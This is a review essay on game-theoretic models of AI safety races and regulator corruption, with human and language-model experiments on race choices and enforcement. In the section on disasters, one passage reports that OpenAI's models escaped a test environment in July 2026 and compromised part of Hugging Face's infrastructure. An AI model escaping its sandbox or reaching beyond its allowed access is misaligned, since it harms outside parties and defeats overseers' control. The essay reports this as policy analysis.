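Legitimate payments to enforcers can also reduce corruption. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012), in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, model punishers who break the rules themselves with impunity. They find that small payments from cooperators to punishers can destabilise this corruption and allow honest punishment to spread.

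### Umpires who imitate corrupt umpires

In the condition above, L is fixed. Lee, Iwasa and colleagues (2019), in *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption*, instead let the cost of being corrupt depend on how many people are checking. Two players meet under an umpire, and each pays the umpire a fee f. A player can cooperate, which costs it c and gives the other player b, or defect. An honest umpire fines a defector A, and a corrupt one takes a smaller bribe B. With b = 1, c = 0.5, f = 0.2, A = 2 and B = 0.2, a player whose partner cooperates earns:

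| | Honest umpire | Corrupt umpire |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Defect** | −1.2 | 0.6 |

Before the game, a player can pay h (0.1 here) to find out whether the umpire is corrupt. Prudent cooperators pay and refuse to play under corrupt umpires, while prudent defectors pay and refuse to play under honest ones. Optimistic cooperators and defectors don't pay, and play without knowing which kind of umpire they have. Players and umpires each copy successful members of their own group.

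When all umpires are honest, checking them is a waste of money, so optimistic cooperators, who don't check, take over. With no defectors to offer bribes, corrupt umpires earn the same as honest ones. Corruption can then spread by chance, and a bribe from an occasional defector gives corrupt umpires an advantage. Once umpires are corrupt, defectors do better than cooperators and cooperation collapses.

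Prudent cooperators cause the recovery. Under corrupt umpires, the player population settles at 75% prudent cooperators and 25% optimistic defectors at these values. Only one pair in sixteen then agrees to play, so a corrupt umpire earns an average of about 0.05 per pair, including bribes, while an honest umpire would earn 0.4. Honesty therefore spreads among umpires, checking becomes unnecessary again, and the cycle restarts.

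By Lee and colleagues' formulas, umpires are honest 72% of the time when there are ten umpires, exploration is rare, and players always copy whoever earns more. For another 8% of the time, umpires are corrupt but players still cooperate, and for the remaining 20%, cooperation has broken down. These shares don't depend on the fine, the bribe or the fee, as long as the basic conditions of the game hold. In larger populations with more exploration, the system can stop cycling between these states and settle at a steady level of corruption.

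Honest umpires can return only if the cost of checking, h, is below √(f(f + B)), which is 0.28 at these values. Ulf Dieckmann, one of the model's creators, points out in a 2019 news release from his institute, IIASA, that vigilance also has to continue when corruption seems low.

Lee and colleagues' model is weakest as a guide to AI where it assumes that players can punish a corrupt umpire by refusing to do business under it. They compare this to an international company that stays out of a corrupt country. An AI developer that needs a particular market may be unable to stay out, and an UNSAFE developer would prefer the corrupt regulator anyway. Users could refuse to adopt, as the conditional users in Alalawi and colleagues' model do, but they would need to find out about secret payments. Having a single national regulator would not solve the problem, because Lee and colleagues find similar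 cycles when one umpire always chooses whichever option currently gives it the higher payoff.

### More power to punish

The umpires in that model can't use the threat of a fine to demand a larger bribe. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, discusses a 2017 experiment with 274 people in Canada in which leaders could. He ran it with Patrick Francois, Shayan Pourahmadi and Joseph Henrich.

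Groups of four to seven played a public goods game. In each round, players divided 10 points between themselves and a common pool, and a randomly chosen leader could use tax money to punish them. In the bribery version, players could also give points to the leader. For each player, the leader had to choose between accepting the points, punishing the player and doing nothing.

Contributions to the pool were 25% lower when bribery was possible. Leaders who could take away 3 points for each tax point had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe as leaders who could take away only 1. Leaders accept bribes because they receive only 0.3 or 0.6 points from each point that a player contributes to the pool, but keep all of each point they receive as a bribe. The evolutionary model therefore predicts that leaders will punish players for offering them too little, and that stronger leaders will extract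 more.

The team also tried two kinds of transparency. Partial transparency showed players how much the leader had contributed to the pool. Full transparency showed all the leader's decisions as well, including bribes. The effects on contributions, in standard deviations, were:

| Leader's power and return on the pool | Allowing bribery | Adding partial transparency | Adding full transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
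| Weak leader, low return | −0.21 | −0.10 | about 0 |
| Strong leader, low return | −0.53 | about 0 | +0.47 |
| Weak leader, high return | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Strong leader, high return | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Muthukrishna argues that transparency can backfire because it shows people that others are contributing little or taking bribes. The evidence for this is thin. The one clear case of harm was small and occurred under partial transparency, which revealed how little leaders contributed but not the bribes. Full transparency helped except where leaders were weak and returns were low, where it made no difference.

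A leader caught taking bribes in the experiment lost nothing, so the experiment didn't test exposure in the sense of L. The software chose a new leader at random each round to prevent anyone from building a reputation. Publishing a regulator's decisions might work much better if the regulator could lose its budget or licence as a result.

*Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (2022), a theoretical study of the same factors, finds that stronger leaders can raise contributions, so the harm from strong leaders is also not a general result. It finds that corruption lowers cooperation when cooperators are more inclined to bribe.

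### Peers as a safeguard against a corrupt fund

If the central enforcer takes bribes, participants might go back to punishing one another. Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues (2014), in *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society*, test this by adding bribery to the common fund model of Sigmund and colleagues. A new type of player, the corruptor, contributes nothing and pays the fund's authority 0.35 to avoid punishment. An honest fund member pays 1.7 in total for the project contribution and the fee. The authority isn't a player and always accepts the bribe.

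They also add a hybrid type, which pays into the fund and punishes free riders itself. In a population of 100, the long-run shares are:

| | Weak fund | Strong fund | Strong fund, hybrids allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishers | 93% | 10% | under 1% |
| Fund members | 1% | 35% | 1% |
| Hybrids | – | – | 96% |
| Corruptors | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| Free riders | 2% | 11% | under 1% |
| Players who stay out | 2% | 20% | 1% |
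| Contributors who never punish | 1% | 3% | under 1% |

A strong fund does badly on its own because it fines peer punishers for not paying in. A lone fund member does better than the peer punishers when its presence raises each one's expected fine by more than the fee it pays. In groups of five drawn from 100 players, this happens when the fine is above about 17, which is about 25 times the fee. Fund members then displace the peer punishers, the only players who could sanction corruptors.

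The bribe in this model is fixed at 0.35 regardless of the fine, so the damage from high fines comes from the loss of peer punishment rather than from larger bribes. In practice, high fines could cause both.

Abdallah and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs both central and decentralised enforcement. For AI, this would mean that a regulator shouldn't penalise developers for exposing rivals or refusing to work with them. But peer punishers in this model, as in the original, depend on players being able to stay out of the game. AI developers can't opt out, so they could replace a corrupt regulator only if they had effective sanctions that were easy to impose.

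### AI results that depend on honest regulators

Few if any evolutionary models of AI regulation appear to have included bribery or capture in their payoffs by 2026. The 2026 tax model is similar, but it isn't about AI. Several of the AI results would change if regulators could take bribes.

Vigilant pay is the most exposed to bribery. In the example with a disaster risk of 0.6 and s = 1.5, an UNSAFE company with a SAFE rival earns 60 per round if its auditor keeps quiet and about 33 if the auditor reports it, so it could offer a bribe of up to about 27. The auditor risks only its pay of 1.2, assuming that both sets of payoffs are in the same units.

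The auditor's pay doesn't have to reach 27 to restore deterrence, because a company that expects to pay a large bribe may prefer to be SAFE. By the risk-dominance test, imitation favours SAFE once the bribe exceeds about 21 per round. That is still more than 17 times the auditor's pay, and it assumes that every concealed violation comes to light. Losing a licence would be a stronger threat, because the auditor would lose every other client too. But at a profit of 0.2 per company, it would have to lose the equivalent of about 105 clients for each round of bribes. The incentives that Bova and colleagues recommend may therefore be far too small to prevent corruption, even if they are large enough to prevent laziness.

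The outside institution in the pledge model has the same weakness. At a disaster risk of 0.6, its sanctions would stop favouring SAFE if violators could avoid them with bribes of less than about 20 per round. Pledges don't help, because a violator can bribe the institution after signing.

Conditional trust protects against bribery only while fines are modest. In the model of Alalawi and colleagues, a regulator that loses its users loses funding of 4. If an exposed bribe costs it the funding from one encounter, the chance of exposure must be above 37.5% to deter bribery at a fine of 1.5, and above 75% at a fine of 3. For fines above 4, even certain exposure isn't enough. Conditional trust would deter bribery at higher fines if the boycott lasted longer or if journalists investigated regulators, as commentators do in *Media and responsible AI governance*.

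Governments can also be bribed. In one set of simulations by Li and colleagues, the government gains only 2 by regulating when no company is truthful. A bribe slightly above 2 would therefore stop it from starting to regulate, which is less than the 10 it costs a company to produce true information. The bribe would have to be larger if the government lost more reputation by not acting.

The boundaries of the dilemma zone don't depend on honest regulators, because they come from races in which nobody enforces anything.

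### When companies shape the rules

Regulators can be captured legally. Muthukrishna suggests that lobbying and campaign funding may work as legal "bribes" in rich countries, where their cost is less visible. Exposure does little to deter something legal, so L may be close to zero. Bova and colleagues raise another possible route to capture, asking whether start-ups that audit AI companies could avoid being bought by those companies.

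The race payoffs give some idea of what captured rules would look like. An industry that collectively controlled the regulator would want enforcement in the dilemma zone but oppose it below a disaster risk of 1 − 1/s, whatever the harm to outsiders. Captured rules would therefore leave the same harmful races UNSAFE as voluntary pledges do.

A single company would want the rules to bind everyone but itself. At a disaster risk of 0.6, two SAFE developers earn 51 each per round. If one wins an exemption and switches to UNSAFE, it earns 61 and its rival earns 0.6. The rival loses more from the exemption than the first company gains, so it might lobby successfully against it. But if the rival can't block the exemption, its best response is to seek one too, which raises its earnings to 31. Both companies are then UNSAFE and earn less than under the original rules, but the regulator can still truthfully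 report that neither has broken any rules.

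## Experiments with people and with language models

The models described so far calculate what developers and regulators would do if they copied whoever earned more. Experiments can offer the same payoffs to people or language models and record what the participants choose. One experiment with people and one with language models use the AI race itself, and others put language models in the roles of users, developers and regulators. The evidence on how people respond to punishment comes from older experiments unrelated to AI.

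### People in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the experiment. Each participant ran a company in a technological race against one other participant.

In each round, companies received the standard 2019 payoffs and moved forward 1 step if they played SAFE or 1.5 steps if they played UNSAFE. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied shared the prize.

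A company's disaster risk rose with the share of rounds in which it had played UNSAFE, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Only a company that won or tied the race faced this risk. If a disaster happened, the company lost everything it had earned in the race. After every round, participants saw both companies' choices, earnings and progress.

No treatment included sanctions. Participants couldn't slow a rival down, pay for an enforcer or sign an agreement, so the experiment tests only the models' predictions about a race without enforcement.

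It also differs from the original race in one important way. Speed determines who wins but doesn't make the race end sooner, so participants compare total earnings rather than earnings per round. With p as the maximum disaster risk, a participant who made the same choice in all nine rounds of an average race could expect:

| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Always SAFE** | 59 | 5.4 |
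| **Always UNSAFE** | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

Two SAFE companies earn more than two UNSAFE ones when p is above 0.13. By the risk-dominance test, imitation favours SAFE when p is above 0.66. The 10% group was therefore just inside the innovation zone, the 60% group was in the dilemma zone and the 90% group was in the compliance zone. These thresholds fit the earlier calculation for developers who count total earnings, in which the innovation zone almost disappears.

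### How people responded to risk

From the second round on, participants chose UNSAFE 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They had also expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict UNSAFE play, but found that these attitudes did not.

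Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. In a simple comparison, its members chose UNSAFE significantly more often than the other two groups. This is weak evidence that risk matters, because the comparison treats two people who played each other as independent, although each influenced the other's choices. The groups also took part at different times, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When the researchers allowed for the pairing and for nationality, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant.

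The result at 90% is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. In theory, the compliance zone needs no enforcement, yet participants there chose UNSAFE more than half of the time. Doing so also lowered their earnings. If 44% of rivals were always SAFE and the rest always UNSAFE, a SAFE participant would expect to earn about 29 units and an UNSAFE one about 9.

An evolutionary modeller could reply that people who saw these earnings would soon switch to SAFE. The experiment can't test this because each person played a single race and saw only one rival, so nobody could copy the most successful participants. But it shows that a high private risk isn't enough to make inexperienced players careful. This matters for AI because developers may get little practice before the most important race.

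### Matching a rival and falling behind

A rival's previous move predicted people's choices better than the level of risk did. In one regression, participants had about 2.4 times the odds of playing UNSAFE if their rival had played UNSAFE in the previous round. That would raise a 50% chance of playing UNSAFE to about 70%.

Part of this association may come from the pair's earlier history rather than the rival's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to use a type of regression that allows each pair its own general level of UNSAFE play. In that type of regression, the estimated effect of the rival's last move was less than half as large as in the comparable regression and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their original plan did not include any of these associations, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect.

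The evidence for the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. The effect of a participant's position depended on what both companies had done in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients of the fullest regression gives:

| Previous round | Odds of UNSAFE for each step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both SAFE | 26% lower |
| Participant SAFE, rival UNSAFE | 8% lower |
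| Participant UNSAFE, rival SAFE | 19% higher |
| Both UNSAFE | 23% higher |

Falling behind is associated with noticeably more UNSAFE play only after a round in which both companies were SAFE. This estimate is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the regression leaves out participants' first-round choices. After a participant's own UNSAFE choice, falling behind is associated with less UNSAFE play.

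The reversal doesn't prove that being ahead makes people take more risks. UNSAFE play moves a company ahead, so people inclined to play UNSAFE are in the lead more often, and this could hide a tendency to take risks when behind. An experimenter would have to assign leads at random to separate the effect of position from people's existing inclinations.

The more useful finding for the models is that people react to their rivals at all. Models that include only permanently SAFE and permanently UNSAFE developers leave out this reaction. If one violation makes another more likely, preventing the first has a larger benefit than those models imply.

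### The fitted evolutionary model

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One always plays SAFE and another always plays UNSAFE. The other two copy the rival's previous move, with one starting SAFE and the other starting UNSAFE.

Always SAFE is not a stable strategy in this model at any of the three risk levels. A rival that plays UNSAFE once and then copies its SAFE opponent wins by half a step. In a nine-round race, its disaster risk is 10% even when the maximum is 90%, and its expected payoff is about 99 units instead of 59. A regulator that checked each round separately would have only one chance to catch it.

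At a maximum risk of 90%, the copier that starts SAFE does best. Against an UNSAFE rival, it stays half a step behind for the whole race, never wins and so never faces a disaster. This result depends on the rule that only winners can suffer a disaster, so it would not hold in an industry where an accident could also ruin the company in second place.

With strong selection (β = 2), the model's predictions are far from what people did. The predicted figures come from a reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse*:

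| Maximum disaster risk | Predicted UNSAFE play, strong selection | People's UNSAFE play |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

The model comes close to the data only when β is 0.01 and players explore at random 5% of the time. At that β, a player has only a 62% chance of copying someone who earned 50 units more. The fitted model reproduces the general pattern, with more UNSAFE play at 10% and little difference between 60% and 90%.

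This agreement is only weak evidence about whether people imitate success. The four strategies form two mirror-image pairs, so if noise made them all equally common, exactly half of all choices would be UNSAFE. A very noisy version of the model will therefore predict a rate near the 56–64% observed in people, however they made their choices. The fit does suggest that predictions of almost total compliance or almost total violation, which are common in this literature, are too extreme for people who are new to the game.

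### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* runs the same race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Five are small, cheap models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Only Opus 5 was among the strongest models of mid-2026, so the word "frontier" in the paper's subtitle overstates how advanced most of them were.

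The models differed far more from one another than from people as a group. Over the first five rounds, UNSAFE play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and people were in between at 56%. Responses to risk varied too. For the five smaller models, each figure here covers ten races:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
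| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |

Of the models in this table, GPT-5.4-nano is the most similar to people, but only in its averages. People's choices depended mainly on the rival's last move, which had little influence on GPT-5.4-nano. A clustering program found eleven common patterns in the sequences of play. People showed all eleven, while 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them.

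Claude Opus 5 chose UNSAFE in nearly every decision at the lowest risk level and in almost none at the highest. It chose UNSAFE in 33% of decisions overall, which implies that it also nearly always chose SAFE at the middle level. At each level, it therefore made the choice that gives two identical companies the higher payoff.

The evolutionary model predicts UNSAFE play at the middle level, because an UNSAFE player there can exploit a SAFE rival. But Opus 5 was playing a copy of itself, which tended to make the same choice, so neither side took advantage of the other. The experiment doesn't show whether Opus 5 would stay SAFE against a different model that might play UNSAFE. If several AI companies relied on copies of one model for such decisions, they might coordinate more easily than the theory assumes.

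Language models also responded strongly to instructions about their character. In separate races, the prompt described a company's executive on a six-level scale from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised UNSAFE play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitude to risk was barely related to play, though this comparison is indirect because people's own attitudes were measured, while the models were given theirs in the prompt. Even so, a researcher can greatly change a model's level of compliance by changing one sentence.

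It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The paper tests comprehension on a different and much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. Replacing the words SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q, and changing the story around the game, changed how often it played UNSAFE by up to 34 percentage points. The seven main models may have understood the race better, but they were not given the same test, so their choices are weak evidence of strategic reasoning.

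### Races with three to five companies

In theory, each extra competitor makes safety harder to sustain. When companies compare total earnings and the prize dominates, imitation favours SAFE if the disaster risk exceeds 1 − 1/(N × H_N), which is the earlier formula without the speed advantage. This threshold is 67% with two companies, 82% with three, 88% with four and 91% with five. At a maximum risk of 90%, a race should therefore move from the compliance zone into the dilemma zone when a fifth company joins.

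*Humans Are More Diverse* tested larger races only with the two small OpenAI models:

| | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, all risk levels | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5-nano, maximum risk 90% | 13% | 29% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, all risk levels | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, maximum risk 90% | 82% | 84% | 85% |

Neither model shows the predicted change at five companies. GPT-5.4-nano played UNSAFE much more often in these larger races than in the two-company race, where its rate was about 55%, but the larger races had no matching two-company condition. Adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies. So the prediction about extra competitors remains open, and nobody appears to have tested it with people in this race.

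In races without an assigned character, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing UNSAFE 33% of the time when last and 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead. With characters more willing to take risks, leaders chose UNSAFE more often than players who were behind, possibly because frequent UNSAFE play had put them in the lead. Position made almost no difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

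### Language models as users, developers and regulators

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* studies enforcement rather than the race. It uses the payoffs of Alalawi and colleagues' game and has a language model play each of the three roles. All three players in a game are either GPT-4o or Mistral Large. Both models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would play.

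In single-round games, the most common outcomes compare with the evolutionary predictions as follows:

| Users and cost of enforcement | Evolutionary prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional trust, low cost | Adoption, SAFE, enforcement | Mostly as predicted | Refusal, UNSAFE, no enforcement |
| Conditional trust, high cost | Little enforcement | Often adoption, SAFE, enforcement | Refusal, UNSAFE, no enforcement |
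| Unconditional trust, high cost | Usually adoption, UNSAFE, no enforcement | Mostly refusal, with mixed choices by developers | Adoption, SAFE, enforcement |

Conditional trust, in which users adopt only under regulators known to enforce, worked with GPT-4o and failed completely with Mistral Large. The theory can partly account for the failure, since the earlier analysis found that a state without trust, safety or enforcement can also persist in this game. In evolutionary models, populations escape that state through chance and repeated copying, which a single-round game lacks. GPT-4o and Mistral Large may have ended up in different stable states of the same game.

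The favourable result for GPT-4o was also fragile. When the prompt gave one of the three players a personality, such as a strict or lenient regulator, most games with either model ended in refusal, UNSAFE development and no enforcement. When the same three players played ten rounds with unconditional trust, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated at first but less so later, while its users showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and later recovered.

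One result agrees with the theory of bounties. In single-round games without conditional trust, GPT-4o regulators enforced more often when the reward for catching violators was larger, even if enforcement was expensive. But the study can't test the cycle in which successful enforcement removes the regulator's income, because the players don't copy one another and ten rounds give such a cycle little time to appear.

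*Media and responsible AI governance* also has GPT-4o and Mistral Large play single rounds of its four-player game, with the same limitations. It predicts that commentators who always investigate developers can replace official enforcement. This would be worth testing with people, since readers may ignore accurate reports or distrust the commentators.

### People who can punish one another

Evidence on sanctions comes from earlier experiments on shared resources and public goods. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) had groups of eight people draw on a common resource that yielded less for everyone if they overused it. Some groups could talk and make agreements, some could pay to fine one another, and some could do both.

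The results, as a share of the highest possible yield in the version with large individual budgets, were:

| Condition | Yield | Yield after fines and their costs |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% | – |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, group decides against fines | 56% | – |
| One discussion, group decides to use fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines without an agreement made people behave better but left them poorer than if they had been unable to punish. With an agreement, groups rarely needed the fines and kept almost all of the gain. This is the best laboratory support for the idea behind safety pledges, that people should first agree on what counts as a violation and then sanction violators.

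This support is limited because only a handful of groups chose whether to use fines, and those that chose them may have been more cooperative to begin with. Each group agreed as a whole, so the experiment didn't include players like those in the pledge model who refuse to pledge and can then violate without punishment. It also didn't include a race in which an early violation could win everything before the others responded.

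Two later experiments tested the predictions of Sigmund and colleagues about peer punishment and common funds. In the experiment by Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, most participants chose a fund that fined non-payers, although they had to pay for it even when nobody was free riding. In *The Evolution of Sanctioning Institutions*, Boyu Zhang and colleagues (2014) let participants learn from one another's results, which makes their experiment a closer test of imitation. A fund emerged only when it punished second-order free riders, as the theory predicts, but peer punishment was more stable than Zhang and colleagues had expected.

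These experiments support the claim that a common fund must be able to fine people who comply but won't pay into it, but they don't show that AI developers could set up such a fund. The participants played a public goods game, in which everyone can gain together, whereas in a short AI race one company can take nearly the whole prize. Punishment by the fund was also automatic, so the experiments didn't test weak or corrupt enforcement.

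### Inspectors who choose whether to inspect

Heiko Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) reports a laboratory version of the inspection game in which enforcement was a choice. Some participants could steal money, and others could pay to inspect them and earned a reward for catching a thief. Rauhut compared mild and severe punishments.

Tsebelis's argument predicts that severe punishment will reduce inspection and leave the crime rate unchanged. Inspectors did inspect less when punishment was severe, but people also stole less, contrary to the prediction.

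Both results make sense if inspectors adjust more slowly or less completely than the theory assumes. In the earlier calculation with slow regulators, a higher fine improved compliance for a long period before violations returned, and a laboratory session may be too short to show that return. A large penalty may also frighten people, however unlikely it is. Rauhut's experiment therefore confirms that regulators paid for each violation they catch inspect less when penalties rise, but it gives no reason to think that higher fines are useless.

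Only this experiment and the bribery experiment that Muthukrishna describes let the enforcer decide whether to punish. Neither paid enforcers for preventing violations, so no comparable experiment has tested on people whether paying auditors for vigilance works. Nor has one tested the claim that users can keep regulators honest by adopting only under good ones. The evidence for that claim so far comes from calculations and from two outdated language models, whose results conflicted.

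The two-company race would be a convenient way to test an external regulator. Suppose the regulator took 0.6 steps from a company for each UNSAFE round and left the payoffs per round unchanged. An UNSAFE company would then advance 0.9 steps, and even one violation would put it behind a SAFE rival. A player who always chose UNSAFE against a SAFE rival would expect about 22 units instead of 59, so the theory predicts SAFE play at all three risk levels, including the 10% level, where two UNSAFE companies would each have earned about 2 units more. A second group could face the sanction only after signing a pledge. No experiment with people appears to have tried either version, so the central predictions about regulating an AI race remain untested on human players.

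## How closely the assumptions match AI developers and regulators

These models have been tested so little on people that their credibility depends largely on whether their assumptions fit the AI industry. Most of the race models assume about 100 interchangeable developers who meet at random, copy whoever earns more and compete for one prize. They also assume that the disaster risk is fixed, that a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it, and that sanctions slow a developer down. Some of these assumptions could be badly wrong without changing the conclusions much, but others determine whether there is a dilemma at all.

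### Fewer developers, who look ahead

A population of 100 makes safety look easier to sustain than it would be among a few leading companies. Suppose that the prize is large and that each race still pairs two developers, drawn from a population of Z. The fixation probabilities then favour SAFE when

p_r > 1 − (Z − 2) / [(3Z − 2) × s]

For a very large Z, this threshold is the usual 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, it is 0.78 with 100 developers, 0.81 with ten, 0.85 with five and 0.90 with three. With two developers it reaches 1, so imitation never favours SAFE. The threshold rises in smaller industries because copying depends on relative payoffs, and a violator with few rivals gains an advantage partly by lowering their average payoff. The risk at which SAFE becomes jointly better stays at 0.33, so the dilemma zone grows as the industry shrinks.

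The assumption that companies learn by imitation is harder to defend for a few large companies than for many small ones. Bova and colleagues concede that large companies may be more rational and forward-looking, and so less likely to copy others. They keep the assumption because even the few companies that can afford frontier systems must choose among many applications whose value they can't predict. These companies are therefore likely to experiment and imitate what works. Bova and colleagues also cite the method's close ties to agent-based simulation and reinforcement learning, and call it a useful first approximation.

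Most of the dilemma zone would remain if developers calculated their best choice instead of imitating others. At s = 1.5, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma up to a disaster risk of 0.67, so a developer that calculates would also choose UNSAFE. Above that risk, two far-sighted companies could settle on SAFE, whereas imitation still leads to UNSAFE up to 0.78.

Foresight would matter more if the same companies raced each other repeatedly. Each could play SAFE until the other violates, and UNSAFE in every race after that. At a disaster risk of 0.6, a violator earns 61 per round instead of 51 in the current race, but only 31 per round in later races. If each race counts equally, this threat deters violations when the chance of another race is at least 33%. At a risk of 0.4, the temptation to violate is larger, so the chance must be at least 89%. A few far-sighted companies might therefore restrain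 one another without a regulator, but not in a race they expect to be the last.

### Developers with many rivals and developers with few

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, replaced random meetings with networks, in which each developer races against and copies only those it is linked to. The results barely changed on a square grid, where every developer has the same number of rivals, but changed a lot on scale-free networks, where most developers have a few links and a handful of hubs have very many. In short races, the hubs made UNSAFE play much less common in the dilemma zone, though they didn't eliminate it.

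Developers in this simulation add up their earnings from all their races. With a disaster risk of 0.5, s = 1.5 and no detection, a SAFE hub with 50 SAFE rivals earns 2,550 per round, while a developer with four rivals earns at most about 305, so the small developers copy the hub. They also copy an UNSAFE hub, but it then loses the SAFE rivals it was exploiting, and its earnings settle at 1,925. When hubs compete after all their rivals have copied them, SAFE therefore wins wherever developers jointly earn more from it.

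Cimpeanu and colleagues found that this advantage nearly vanishes if developers compare their average earnings per race, and that scale-free networks then behave much like the grid. The result therefore depends on whether companies imitate the firm with the largest total profit or the one with the highest average profit per market. Developers in the model also differ only in how many races they enter. They all have the same speed and costs, so the model does not represent a company with ten times the computing power of its rivals.

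Cimpeanu and colleagues then made the best-connected developers, or hubs, permanently SAFE. In a short race in the dilemma zone, converting a few hubs made many other developers SAFE. In the innovation zone, it reduced UNSAFE play more gradually. In long races, making only the largest hub, one developer in a thousand, permanently SAFE was usually enough to make everyone SAFE. This happened even where developers would have earned more by taking risks, so regulating hubs can cause over-regulation.

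*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* raises a similar difficulty for models of people interacting with AI agents. It describes many of these models as highly stylised and asks how they could represent such varied participants, or laws that change along with the technology.

### What the runner-up gets

More of the theory depends on the single prize than on the size of the population. A SAFE developer loses everything to a faster rival, so one violation can make safety pointless, and retaliation comes too late.

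Suppose instead that the runner-up receives a share κ of the prize when it finishes, whatever happens to the winner. With a large prize, imitation favours SAFE when

p_r > 1 − (1 + 2κ) / [s × (3 − 2κ)]

At s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.71 if the runner-up gets a tenth of the prize, and to 0.60 if it gets a quarter. If it gets half, the threshold falls to 0.33 and the dilemma zone disappears. Several companies already sell competing general-purpose models, which fits a divided market better than a single prize. A race to build a system that gives its owner lasting dominance would be closer to the single-prize assumption, but nobody knows whether current competition is such a race.

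### A known risk that only the violator bears

At s = 1.5, the dilemma zone begins at a disaster risk of 0.33, so at least one violator in three would lose everything it had gained. If the true risk were 5%, SAFE would be jointly better only if skipping all precautions made developers less than about 5% faster. At s = 1.5, a 5% risk would justify enforcement only if the harm to outsiders from a disaster were more than 8.5 times a SAFE developer's share of the prize.

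Rare disasters also distort imitation, because real companies see only what has happened to their rivals so far. If three companies in a race violate safety rules and each has a 5% risk of disaster, there is an 86% chance that none of them suffers one.

A developer's AI systems can harm other companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The incident is also hard to classify as SAFE or UNSAFE, because testing would normally count as a precaution in the game models.

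Bova and colleagues tried a version in which a disaster at one AI company hurts all of them, for example through a government backlash. The dilemma zone grew because disasters became more likely, but regulators could also deter companies more easily because the companies had more to lose. Relaxing the assumption that a disaster hurts only the company responsible therefore strengthens the case for auditing, provided companies recognise the shared danger.

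### Developers who build on one another's models

The race models treat each developer as the sole maker of its product. But a hospital's AI system may start as one company's general-purpose model, which a second company adapts to medical work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, models such a chain. It uses classical game theory, so both companies look ahead instead of copying others.

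In its simplest form, a generalist first brings the product to a safety level β₀, and a specialist then raises it to β₁. (The β here is a level of safety.) Customers pay more for safer products, and the two companies share the revenue. With δ as the generalist's share, and both revenue per unit of safety and the cost factors set to 1, their profits are

generalist: δβ₁ − β₀²
specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

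A regulator can set a minimum for β₀, for β₁ or for both, and the companies always obey. If they share revenue equally, the formulas give:

| Minimum required | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
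| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | under 0.01 |
| Specialist 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Generalist 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

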